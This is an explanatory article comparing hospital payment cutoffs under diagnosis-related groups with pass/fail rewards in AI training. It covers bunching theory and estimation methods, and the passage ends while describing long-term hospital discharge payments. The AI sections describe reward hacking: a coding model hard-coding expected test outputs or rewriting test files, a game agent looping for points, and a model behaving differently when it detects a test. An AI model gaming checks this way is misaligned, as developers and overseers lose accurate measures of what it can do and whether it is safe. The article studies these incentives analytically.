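# How payment rules tied to measured outcomes change behaviour: hospital payment cutoffs and AI reward design

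## How hospitals are paid by diagnosis and how AI systems are rewarded

In many countries, governments and insurers pay hospitals a fixed price for each patient, set in advance according to the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The hospital usually receives the same amount whether the patient is cheap or expensive to care for. To apply these prices, payers sort patients into categories using information that hospital staff measure or record, such as days in a bed, a newborn's weight, hours on a ventilator, or a second diagnosis. At certain values, called cutoffs, the price changes abruptly. In Germany, a hospital can be paid considerably more for a baby recorded at 1,490 grams than for one recorded at 1,510 grams.

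In a related arrangement, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The score often jumps at a cutoff between pass and fail. Economists have long studied how hospitals behave near their payment cutoffs, but the equivalent research on AI models is much newer.

### From repaying costs to fixed prices

When Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began in 1965, it reimbursed hospitals for their costs. A hospital received interim payments during the year and reported its costs at the end, and Medicare settled the difference. Medicare's yearly hospital bill rose from $3 billion in 1967 to $37 billion in 1983, according to *Medicare Hospital Prospective Payment System* (2001), a history by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services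 (HHS). Part of the rise came from growing enrolment, general inflation and expensive new technology. But a hospital that spent more also got more back, and policy-makers blamed the payment method for a good part of the increase.

In 1983 Congress replaced Medicare's cost-based reimbursement with prospective payment, which pays hospitals a price per case fixed in advance. A hospital keeps the difference if it spends less than that price and bears the loss if it spends more, though it gets some extra money for extremely costly cases.

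Prices are set by diagnosis-related group (DRG), and all cases in one DRG carry the same base payment. Researchers at Yale University began developing DRGs in the late 1960s to monitor the quality of care and the use of hospital services, according to *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRG)* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. New Jersey began using the groups to set hospital prices in the late 1970s, and Congress then adopted them for all of Medicare. Germany made a DRG system compulsory in 2004 and Switzerland did so in 2012.

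### How a payer computes the price

Each DRG has a relative weight, which is roughly the average cost of treating patients in that group divided by the average cost of all patients. The core of the payment is one multiplication:

payment = base rate × relative weight

In 2001 a concussion had a weight of 0.5422 and a heart transplant 19.0098, so Medicare paid about 35 times as much for the transplant. The base rate is a national dollar amount that CMS adjusts for local wages. For the year that began in October 2026, it is $6,848.98 for operating costs, with a smaller separate rate for buildings and equipment, according to the hospital association IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

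The Inspector General's 2001 history gives an invented but realistic example. A 72-year-old woman in San Francisco falls off her porch, breaks her left thigh bone and needs surgery. Medicare multiplies the labour part of the base rate, $2,809.18, by the local wage index of 1.4193 to get $3,987.07, then adds the non-labour part of $1,141.85 to get an adjusted base rate of $5,128.92. It multiplies that by 1.8128, the weight for her DRG, to get a payment of $9,297.71. Because this hospital also trains doctors and treats many poor patients, Medicare adds 21.57 percent, bringing the total to $11,303.23. Her care cost $9,983.64 over five days, so the hospital made $1,319.59. A sixth day would have raised the cost but not the payment.

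The woman also had diabetes, and that second diagnosis helped put her in the group for patients with complications.

### Where the cutoffs lie

Within a DRG, a hospital receives no more money for a slightly sicker patient. At the border between two DRGs, the weight changes abruptly, and so does the payment. Economists call a cutoff a "notch" if the total payment jumps there and a "kink" if only the rate of payment changes. Medicare's extra payments for very costly patients have a kink. Once a hospital's costs for a stay pass a high threshold, Medicare generally covers 80 percent of the costs above it, so a hospital one dollar over the threshold receives an extra 80 cents.

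Payment also depends on length of stay, because the standard rate applies only to stays within set limits. In Germany the lower limit is a third of the average stay for the DRG, and never less than two days, according to *Assessing DRG cost accounting with respect to resource allocation and tariff calculation* (Vogl, 2012). The payer makes a deduction for stays below the lower limit and pays a supplement for stays above the upper one. Switzerland sets its lower limit in the same way. Lausanne University Hospital began admitting some patients on the morning of surgery instead of the evening before, and *Day Admission Surgery Program in a Prospective Payment System* (Grass, Roth-Kleiner and colleagues, 2024) followed the first 105 of them. For 25 patients, skipping the night brought the stay below the limit, and the hospital lost an average of 4,192 Swiss francs per patient. The extra night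 would have cost it about 494 francs. Nobody had considered the money when choosing the patients, so the study shows the size of the incentive but not how hospitals respond to it.

The ordinary US system has a more gradual rule for patients transferred early to another hospital or, in certain DRGs, to follow-up care such as a nursing home. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes it in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025). Medicare generally pays for these stays by the day, with a double rate for the first day, so the payment rises in daily steps towards the full amount. US long-term hospitals have a separate schedule with a much sharper jump.

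Some cutoffs are part of a DRG's definition. German DRGs for newborns are divided by weight, with one cutoff at 1,500 grams. The DRG titles in South Dakota DSS's *Grouper 41 DRG Weights & Geometric Mean Length of Stay* (2025) show that more than 96 hours on a breathing machine can place a patient with a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) in a heavily weighted group.

The cutoffs that touch the most US patients are the severity tiers. CMS divides 156 of its 346 base DRGs into three tiers (no complication, complication, major complication) and another 110 into two, which with the undivided ones makes 768 payment groups. The watchdog's later study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), gives the prices for pneumonia:

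| Secondary diagnoses on the record | Medicare payment |
|---|---|
| None that counts as a complication | $4,175 |
| At least one minor complication | $5,691 |
| At least one major complication | $8,505 |

A hospital can list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and the most serious one generally sets the payment tier for the whole stay. For a pneumonia stay, the hospital is therefore paid $2,814 more for a major complication than for a minor one, but nothing extra for a second major complication. In fiscal year 2019, nearly two million stays, or 54 percent of those in the highest tier, were there because of only one diagnosis on the record.

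CMS limits which secondary diagnoses count as complications. Since the late 1980s it has not counted a secondary diagnosis that is too closely related to the main one, partly to stop hospitals from being paid twice for what is really one condition. It also revises the list of complications, and for fiscal year 2027 it removed some diagnoses from the complication tier, according to *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet by AHIMA, the professional association for health records staff.

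### Changing the care and changing the record

A hospital can get a case across a payment cutoff in two ways. In a real response, staff change the patient's care, for example by keeping the patient another night or leaving a ventilator running into its fifth day. In a reporting response, they change only what they record. The patient feels the extra night but may never learn of an extra code. The difference also matters to the payer, because an auditor can compare a code with the medical notes, but someone has to judge whether a night that did take place was justified.

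Hospitals can change what they report in response to payment rules without being dishonest. Suppose doctors have been treating acute respiratory failure, a major complication, without always recording it. If payment starts to depend on it and they begin recording every case, the hospital's income rises and its records become more accurate. Upcoding, by contrast, means recording a patient in a better-paid category than the facts warrant. Both appear in billing data as more patients in the higher tier, so they look alike there.

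The Inspector General's 2021 study shows how hard it is to tell from aggregate figures whether patients have become sicker or hospitals have changed how they bill. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, stays in the highest severity tier rose by almost 20 percent while stays in the other tiers fell. Sicker patients normally stay longer, yet the average stay in the highest tier fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days, while the average stay for all patients barely changed. The Inspector General concluded that the cause was probably a change in billing practices rather than in the patients.

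The figures fit that reading. If hospitals move the most serious of their middle-tier patients into the top tier, the average length of stay falls in both tiers with no change in anybody's care, and it did fall in both. But the same pattern would appear if patients had become sicker while hospitals had got faster at treating them. That is plausible, because the total number of stays fell by 5 percent, and if milder cases were moving to outpatient clinics, the patients left in hospital would be sicker on average. The evidence for a reporting response is therefore decent but not conclusive. The evidence for upcoding in particular is weaker, because fuller recording would produce the same figures. CMS rejected the recommendation to target such stays for review, though it agreed that nobody had yet established how much of the change was upcoding. Some of it surely was, given that an earlier audit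 by the same office found that hospitals had overbilled Medicare by $1 billion through wrongly assigned codes for severe malnutrition.

### How developers reward AI models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces an answer to a task, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. The adjustments change the model's behaviour even if it has no description of the scoring rules, whereas a hospital manager has to see the price list to respond to it. A capable model may still infer from the task how its answer will be scored.

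In one common method, the algorithm samples several answers to the same task and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, where a correct program earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures are 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes programs like the successes more likely and programs like the failures less likely. A program that failed only the last test gets the same 0 as one that never ran. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the algorithm would have learned nothing from the problem.

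The 1 or 0 in this example comes from an automatic checker, software that runs code against tests or compares a final answer with a known solution. Because the checker returns only pass or fail, the reward has a notch, or sudden jump, much as hospital payment does between severity tiers.

Software can't check the answers to many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a letter, so developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score r, and developers typically fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88 percent. The scores are continuous, so there is no built-in cutoff. This method has a weakness, because the reward model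 learns whatever features went along with people's choices. If the raters tended to favour longer answers, the model will give longer answers higher scores.

Cutoffs also appear after training. Developers and outside testers run a model through evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks. The pass mark is the score at which a decision changes, such as whether a company releases the model or adds safeguards first. On tests for dangerous abilities, scores below the mark are rewarded. An evaluation score does not itself change the model. It first puts pressure on the developer, who can keep adjusting and retesting the model until a version passes. That pressure also affects the model if the developer trains it on similar tasks, or if the model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

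### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In AI, reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A coding model can pass a set of tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or by rewriting the test files if it has access to them. In a much-cited case from 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, assuming that a higher score would mean better racing. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and did not finish the race.

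Rewriting the tests looks like a reporting response, because it improves the record but not the code. The boat really did hit the targets, so its behaviour changed, but in a direction nobody wanted. A real change like this can be as far from the payer's purpose as a false record. The hospital counterpart is keeping a patient an extra night for the sake of the payment.

All these cases are examples of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

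Medicare's original list of complications illustrates the law, but payment incentives explain only part of what happened. Physicians chose conditions that would lengthen a stay by at least a day in at least 75 percent of patients. CMS left the list almost unchanged for 22 years, by which time nearly 80 percent of patients had a listed complication and the list had become much less useful for separating costly patients from less costly ones. One reason was better coding, which hospitals had a strong financial motive to pursue. But CMS also points to stricter criteria for long stays, more care available after discharge, and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. Those changes would have made the list less useful even if payment had not influenced how hospitals coded. A 2007 redefinition removed most chronic diseases from the list and reduced the share of patients with a listed complication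 to about 40 percent.

Goodhart's law applies to smooth rewards as well as to those with cutoffs. A cutoff, or notch, concentrates the incentive on cases just short of the line, where a small change gains the most. Elsewhere, a small change gains almost nothing. Economists therefore look for bunching, a surplus of cases just on the rewarded side.

An optimizer here is any person, organisation or AI system that selects actions for their score on some measure. When the reward depends on that measure and jumps at some value of it, an optimizer might do more of the work the measure was supposed to capture, alter the record, or stay where it is because of friction. Friction is whatever stops it from moving to the point with the highest reward, whether cost, ignorance, scruple or lack of control. Hospitals and AI systems may not respond in the same way. Hospital managers can read the price list,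 but they depend on doctors who may not know the prices or care about them, and the law penalises knowingly false bills. A model in training faces no such penalty unless its developers build one in, and the algorithm that adjusts it can reinforce a loophole that nobody was looking for.

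## What theory predicts when a reward jumps at a cutoff

Economists predict behaviour at a cutoff by asking who would gain from crossing it. An agent's natural score is the score it would get without any reward. Suppose 2,000 agents have natural scores spread evenly between 0 and 20, so each one-point range contains 100 agents. A payer then offers a bonus of 30 for any score of 10 or more, and raising a score costs an agent 5 per point.

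Suppose agents receive a bonus of 30 for scoring at least 10, and each point they add to their natural score costs them 5. An agent with a natural score of 9 spends 5 to reach 10, for a net gain of 25. An agent at 5 spends 25, for a net gain of 5. At 4 the cost equals the bonus, and below 4 it exceeds the bonus. Nobody raises their score past 10, because an eleventh point would cost another 5 and earn nothing. So every agent within 6 points below the cutoff moves to exactly 10, and the rest stay where they were.

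The distribution of scores, which used to be flat, now has a spike of 600 agents at 10 and nobody between 4 and 10. The spike is called bunching, and the 600 agents missing from the range below it are the missing mass. The empty range is a dominated region, meaning a range of outcomes that no agent would choose in the absence of friction.

Friction changes the picture. Suppose that half the agents at every natural score cannot change their scores at all:

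| Score | No bonus | Bonus, everyone can move | Bonus, half cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Between 4 and 10 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Above 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The spike is half as tall and the gap half as deep, but the gap still starts at 4. The gap's width shows how far agents will move their measured outcome to get the bonus, and its depth shows how many of them can.

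A fixed cost of making any change would work differently. If it were 10, only agents within 4 points of the cutoff would still gain by moving, and the gap would shrink to the stretch between 6 and 10. Before this cost, an agent at 9 gains much more by moving than an agent at 5, who gains very little, so small obstacles first deter the agents farthest from the cutoff and the gap fills in from that end.

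The gap in this example is empty only because every agent has the same costs. An agent with a cost of 40 per point would do better to stay at 9. Some tax systems create a dominated region that doesn't depend on anyone's costs. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studies one in Pakistan, where each taxpayer paid a single rate on their whole income and the rate rose from bracket to bracket. Suppose the rate goes from 5 to 6 percent at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000, while someone who earns 505,000 keeps only 474,700. Take-home pay doesn't recover until earnings pass about 505,300. Anyone earning between 500,000 and 505,300 could have more money and more free time by earning 500,000 instead.

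Hospital cutoffs are more like the bonus, because getting a case over the line usually costs something, and an analyst needs to estimate how much. A rough estimate is enough when the payment at stake is much larger than the cost. For the Lausanne surgery patients whose stays fell below the Swiss limit, the hospital lost more than eight times what another night would have cost. A hospital that cared only about money would hardly ever have ended such a stay one night short of the limit.

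### Why a notch is stronger than a kink

Suppose the tax rate on additional income rises from 10 to 20 percent at $300,000. This is a kink, and a taxpayer who goes one dollar over it owes 20 cents on that dollar instead of 10. If the tax bill also jumped by $1,000 at that point, the cutoff would be a notch, and the same dollar would cost the taxpayer about $1,000.

The number of people who bunch at the kink depends on their elasticity, which is the percentage by which income rises when people get to keep 1 percent more of each additional dollar. With an elasticity of 0.3, everyone who would have earned between $300,000 and about $310,800 at the lower rate cuts back to exactly $300,000. With an elasticity of zero, nobody bunches at a kink, but people still bunch at a notch like Pakistan's, because anyone in the dominated region gains by leaving it.

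Cases bunch at a kink where the rate of reward falls. Where the rate rises, as it does at Medicare's threshold for extra payments on very costly stays, theory predicts fewer cases around the cutoff and no spike.

Kleven and Waseem studied every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch, and too few reported incomes just above it. Wage earners showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Yet about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in the dominated regions stayed there. They estimated that without friction, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed.

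A 2008 reform then let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one that had kinks instead of notches. This removed the notches for anyone minimising their tax, and the bunching and missing mass disappeared. At the new kinks, Kleven and Waseem found at most a small excess of wage earners, which they could not distinguish from chance. The comparison is good because the population and the tax authority stayed the same, but the data end in the year of the reform, when people had had little time to learn the new schedule.

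The elasticities behind this bunching were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and lower for wage earners. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), argues against notches mainly on the grounds that they produce large responses even from people with low elasticities. A big enough jump in payment would likewise produce a tall spike at a hospital cutoff even if managers had ordinary motives, so the spike does not show that they are unusually greedy.

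Pakistan also had a notch in how it classified taxpayers, which more closely resembles the border between two DRGs. People who earned more than half their income from self-employment were taxed on the higher self-employed schedule. Kleven and Waseem found too many people just under the 50 percent line and too few just above it, so taxpayers were shifting income between self-employment and other sources to stay in the lower-taxed category.

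### How to estimate the excess

In real data nobody can see the natural scores. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, introduced a way around this using US tax returns, and Saez (2010) published a later version under the same title. The idea is to infer what the distribution would have looked like near the cutoff from its shape further away. Saez in effect drew a straight line across the affected stretch. Later researchers fitted curves, and Kleven and Waseem extended the method to notches. Their version goes as follows:

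1. Sort the records into narrow bins and count the people in each. The Pakistani bins were 100 rupees wide.
2. Set aside a range around the cutoff that is wide enough to contain both the spike and the gap.
3. Fit a smooth curve, normally a polynomial, to the counts outside that range.
4. Extend the curve across the range. It now stands for the counterfactual, meaning the counts there would have been without the cutoff.
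5. Subtract the curve from the actual counts. The surplus on the rewarded side is the bunching, and the shortfall on the other side is the missing mass.
6. Inside the dominated region, divide the actual count by the curve. The result is the share of people whom friction has kept in place.

These steps lead to a simple formula:

bunching = height of the curve × (1 − share stuck) × distance

The distance is how far from the cutoff the furthest bunchers started, or the average of this if people differ.

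In the example where half the agents cannot move, there are 100 agents per point outside the affected range, so the curve runs across that range at 100. The surplus at 10 is 300 agents. Between 4 and 10 there are 50 agents per point where the curve has 100, so half are stuck. The formula becomes 300 = 100 × 0.5 × distance, which gives a distance of 6 points. An agent who is only just willing to climb 6 points for a bonus of 30 must face a cost of 5 per point, so the analyst can infer this cost even though it is not in the data.

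The correction for friction tends to be too small. In the example with a fixed cost of 10, the stretch just below the cutoff is empty, so an analyst who looked only there would conclude that friction kept nobody from moving. The formula would then give a distance of 4 points, when agents without friction would move 6. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat this estimate as a lower bound. For an upper bound they use the point where the actual counts rejoin the curve, though they find this much less robust.

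Kleven and Waseem used judgement to choose the excluded range and the polynomial so that the resulting curve looked credible, then checked how much other choices changed the answer. People also like to report round numbers, which creates spikes unrelated to tax, so a cutoff at a round number needs a further correction.

With this approach, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US payment to low-income workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people begin to owe income tax, and none at any other kink. Self-employed people report much of their own income, and Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can explain the pattern. The US spike may therefore come largely from changes in what people reported, not in what they earned. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income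 with the wages that third parties reported for them, and judged about two-thirds of that group's response to be real.

### How far to trust the smooth curve

The curve matters most where there are no usable data to fit it to. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that if the underlying distribution can have any shape, the number of people at a kink gives no information about the size of the elasticity. A spike can be large because people respond strongly, or because many of them would have earned about that much anyway.

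They illustrate this with a kink at $20,000 and three imaginary populations whose elasticities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. All three produce exactly the same distribution of incomes, so no amount of data from a single tax schedule could distinguish them. The bunchers come from a stretch of incomes about $700 wide in the least responsive population and about $3,000 wide in the most responsive one, but the narrower stretch is about four times as crowded.

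Bunching still supports the weaker conclusion that people respond at all. If the underlying distribution is continuous and the elasticity is zero, nobody bunches at the kink, so Blomquist and colleagues accept that a true spike there rules out an elasticity of zero.

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but are more hopeful about notches, where researchers can infer the elasticity from the width of the empty gap. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but point out that the result depends heavily on the formula assumed for people's preferences. There was also a practical difficulty in Pakistan, where 90 percent of wage earners stayed in the dominated regions, so there was no empty gap to measure.

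Bertanha and colleagues returned to the EITC to test how much the assumed curve matters. For self-employed married people, Saez's straight line gives an elasticity of 0.77, while a model that also uses taxpayers' other characteristics gives 0.55. If the analyst assumes only a limit on how steep the underlying distribution can be, the analyst can conclude only that the elasticity is at least 0.48. In one standard formula for the best top tax rate, an elasticity of 0.77 implies 37 percent and one of 0.48 implies 48 percent, so the choice of curve could change policy. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods roughly agreed. Bertanha and colleagues recommend routinely running several methods and trusting the answer more when it changes little between them.

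Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, shows that the data give a single answer if the counterfactual distribution is analytic. Roughly, this means the distribution is so smooth that its shape over one stretch determines its shape everywhere. Without that condition, Song's method gives a range.

These objections to bunching matter more when a tax economist is estimating the size of an elasticity than when someone is testing whether a payment cutoff changed hospital behaviour. The test requires ruling out a natural lump at the cutoff, which is far easier. The best way to do that is to look at the same quantity at a time or in a place where the cutoff did not apply, as the Pakistani reform made possible.

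### When friction blurs the spike

Real spikes are seldom as clean as the one in the example. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, explain this with a different kind of friction, in which people choose from a limited set of options. A contractor, for example, can accept or decline another job but can't take on a tenth of it. They call the average distance between a person's options "lumpiness".

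With the same bonus of 30, an agent with a natural score of 8 might be able to reach only 8, 9.8 or 11.5. It will choose 11.5, which costs 17.5 and leaves a gain of 12.5. If its only options are 8 and 15, it will stay at 8, because reaching 15 costs more than the bonus. So some of the spike at the cutoff spreads above it, and some agents remain in the gap below, even though every agent is responding as well as it can. At a kink, the same friction spreads the spike to both sides, forming a tent shape.

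This blurring biases the usual estimate. Anagol and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 100,000 taxpayers each, with a true elasticity of 0.3 and a lumpiness of 10,000. The conventional method for kinks gave an average estimate of 0.243, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less than 10 percent of the time. When they made the options even sparser, the estimate was off by more than half. This happens mainly because part of the spread-out spike falls outside the excluded range, so the fitted curve runs too high near the cutoff and the surplus above it looks too small. A more flexible curve makes the error worse because it bends further up into the spike.

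Kleven and Waseem's method for notches errs in the other direction. It assumes that everyone in the dominated region is unable to respond and scales up the bunching to compensate. If those people were responding but had no better option, the correction is too large.

Anagol and colleagues' own estimator averaged 0.307 on the simulated data, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because they generated the data from the same model of friction that the estimator assumes. The simulations still show how badly the conventional method can perform if friction takes this form, and the blurred spikes in real tax data suggest that friction often does.

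### What paid advisers change

Anagol and colleagues also applied their method to small businesses in South Africa from 2014 to 2018. The tax rate for these firms rises at three kinks, from 0 to 7 percent, then to 21 and then to 28. Only some of the firms pay a registered tax practitioner to prepare their return, so comparing them with the rest gives a rough test of how expertise affects bunching.

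| Kink | Lumpiness with adviser (rand) | Lumpiness without (rand) | Elasticity with adviser | Elasticity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5,200 | 7,300 | 2.11 | 1.39 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 28,600 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Upper | 6,400 | 27,200 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Firms with advisers hit the cutoff more precisely at all three kinks. The difference is well established at the lower and middle kinks, but the estimate for firms without advisers at the upper kink is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from below zero to above 60,000 rand. The elasticities don't differ consistently between the two groups. Firms with advisers were more responsive at the lower kink, less responsive at the middle one and about the same at the upper one.

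In the abstract of an earlier version, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) attributed the sharper bunching "primarily" to lower friction rather than a higher elasticity. This is fair for the middle and upper kinks but slightly oversimplifies the lower one, where both friction and elasticity differ. The abstract of a later revision omits the comparison and features the EITC and the costs of complying with value-added tax instead, which may only be a change of emphasis.

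The larger problem is that firms choose whether to hire an adviser. A firm that already keeps careful accounts and watches its tax bill might be more likely to hire one, and it would have hit the cutoff more precisely even without the adviser. The comparison therefore shows that expertise and precision are correlated, but it doesn't show that expertise causes precision.

Still, the finding is useful for reading histograms. A narrow spike at the cutoff is a sign of good control, but a blurred one can reflect just as large a response. If an organisation gets better at hitting the cutoff, its spike may sharpen even though it moves no more cases than before. A sharper spike is also easier to detect with the density tests that regulators can use for monitoring.

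### A system that learns by trial

The agents discussed so far know where the cutoff is and choose how to respond. In AI training, an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns more reward, and the AI model itself may know nothing about the cutoff. A simple theoretical model of this search shows where it should end up and what could prevent that.

Suppose the system's measured result varies between attempts, following a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The system receives a reward of 1 if the result is at or above the cutoff c and 0 otherwise. Training can raise m, but a mean of m carries a penalty of k·m²/2. This penalty stands for any drawback of achieving better results, such as a deduction that developers apply for long computations.

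The expected reward is simply the chance of passing, which is Φ((m − c)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected net reward is

Φ((m − c)/s) − k·m²/2

At the best mean, a small increase in m adds as much to the chance of passing as it adds to the cost. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

φ((m − c)/s)/s = k·m

Here φ is the standard normal density, φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The left side is the gain from raising the mean slightly, and the right side is the cost of doing so.

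Suppose the cutoff is c = 10 and the cost parameter is k = 0.01. If the outcome's standard deviation is s = 1, the best mean is about 11.57, or 1.57 above the cutoff, and the system passes about 94 percent of the time. At that mean, the marginal benefit, φ(1.57), and the marginal cost, 0.01 × 11.57, are both about 0.116. If s = 0.1, the best mean is about 10.27, only 0.27 above the cutoff. The marginal benefit there, φ(2.7)/0.1, is about 0.104, close to the marginal cost of 0.103.

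A system with variable results should settle a safe distance above the cutoff, and that distance shrinks as its results become more consistent. It sits exactly on the cutoff, like the agents in the first example, only when its results don't vary at all. When s = 1, the results form a broad hump centred on 11.57, so someone looking for a spike at 10 might wrongly conclude that the cutoff has had no effect.

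The prediction also requires a cost. If k were zero, a higher mean would always help a little, so the system would keep slowly raising it instead of settling near the cutoff.

Getting there is harder than staying there, because the algorithm learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. This table gives the position for s = 1, using the groups of eight attempts described earlier:

| Mean result | Chance of passing | Gain in that chance per unit of m | Chance that all eight attempts earn the same |
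|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0000015 | almost 100% |
| 7 | 0.13% | 0.004 | 99% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 0.054 | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.399 | under 1% |
| 12 | 97.7% | 0.054 | 83% |
| 13 | 99.87% | 0.004 | 99% |

Far below the cutoff, the learning signal is practically zero, while the cost of effort always pulls the mean down. The equation for the best mean has another solution at about 8.22, where net reward is lowest. A system that starts below 8.22 and moves in small steps towards higher net reward will drift down to almost no effort and never reach the much better position at 11.57. A more consistent system, with s = 0.1, ends up closer to the cutoff but also has to start closer, above about 9.73.

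A hospital manager with a price list can compare the positions on either side of the cutoff and move directly to the better one, even when the hospital starts far from it. A capable AI model that infers the pass mark might do the same. A theory that assumes behaviour changes in small steps would then underestimate the AI model's response.

If the reward is instead linear in the result, so that each unit earns b, the expected reward is b·m and the best mean satisfies b = k·m, or m = b/k. This mean doesn't depend on the cutoff or the spread, so a rate of b = 0.1157 leads to the same mean of 11.57 whether results are consistent or not. The gain from a small improvement is 0.1157 per unit everywhere on the scale, so a system that starts at 5 has as clear an incentive as one that starts at 10, and nothing makes results cluster near 10. This is part of the appeal of replacing cutoffs with linear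 contracts.

### When to expect bunching

For hospitals and AI models alike, the prediction of bunching holds only under certain conditions.

The agent must know where the cutoff is or be able to learn it. In Pakistan, people who had filed tax returns before were less likely to end up in a dominated region, and those who had made that mistake before were more likely to make it again. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts*, use sharp bunching among the self-employed to measure how well people in a neighbourhood understand the EITC. A Norwegian study by Kostøl and Myhre (2021), cited by Anagol and colleagues, attributes at least 30 percent of the friction it estimates to workers' imperfect knowledge of the tax system.

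People respond to what they believe about a cutoff, even when they are wrong. South African firms treated the lowest kink as if crossing it cost them a lump sum of about 340 rand, though the tax law charged no such sum. They may have confused the rate on additional income with the rate on all of it, or they may have been avoiding the hassle of paying. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, found something similar in the US Social Security earnings test, which reduces benefits for some people who claim them while still working. People collected below the kinks, as they would below a notch, and a model in which they mistake kinks for notches fitted the data much better than one of standard rational behaviour. An AI model in training learns about a cutoff by passing it often enough for the algorithm to pick up the difference in reward. Hiding a cutoff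 therefore protects it less from a system that gets many attempts.

The agent must also be able to change the measured result. Self-employed people can change their hours, their invoices or what they declare, while most wage earners have much less room, which probably explains much of why bunching is so much more common among the self-employed. Hospitals can change a discharge date fairly easily. They can't easily change a newborn's weight, but they can change the weight they record. What an AI model can change depends on whether its outputs can affect only the work or also the tests.

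Finally, the gain has to exceed the cost, including the fixed cost of changing anything. In the learning model, raising the spread from 1 to 3 barely changes the best mean, which stays at about 11.6, but cuts the net reward there from 0.27 to 0.03. With a small additional penalty, making no effort would then be the better choice. Adjustment costs can also keep people from changing their behaviour after the incentive has gone. *Earnings Adjustment Frictions* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2016) found that people kept bunching at the earnings test's kink even when the test no longer applied to them.

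## Hospital records: when long-term patients are discharged

A patient who still needs a breathing machine after weeks in an ordinary US hospital may move to a long-term care hospital. For Medicare to classify a hospital this way, its Medicare patients must stay more than 25 days on average. The US had no more than about 40 of these hospitals in the early 1980s and more than 420 by 2014. Most are run for profit, and Medicare provides about two-thirds of their revenue.

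Payment to these hospitals changes sharply at a certain length of stay. Length of stay is hard to fake, so any bunching of discharges around that point should reflect a real change in when patients leave.

### How payment depends on the length of stay

Until October 2002, Medicare paid long-term hospitals their estimated daily cost, so longer stays brought in more money. It then phased in prospective payment over five years. Officials worried that a hospital might admit a patient, collect a price meant for a month of care and discharge the patient within days. So they set a cutoff at five-sixths of the previous year's geometric mean stay for the patient's diagnosis-related group, and paid less for shorter stays. (The geometric mean gives very long stays less weight than the ordinary average.) If the geometric mean is 24 days, the cutoff is day 20.

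For a stay below the cutoff, Medicare paid the lowest of four amounts. The online appendix to Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017), *Strategic Patient Discharge*, works through an invented eight-day stay in a DRG with a cutoff at about 22 days:

| Possible payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own cost for the case | $14,151 |
| 120 percent of the DRG's average daily price, times eight days | $16,304 |
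| A blend of that amount and an ordinary hospital's payment | $21,512 |
| The full price for the DRG | $45,061 |

Medicare would pay $14,151 if the patient left before the cutoff and $45,061 if the patient stayed past it. Further days would not increase the payment unless the case became extremely costly.

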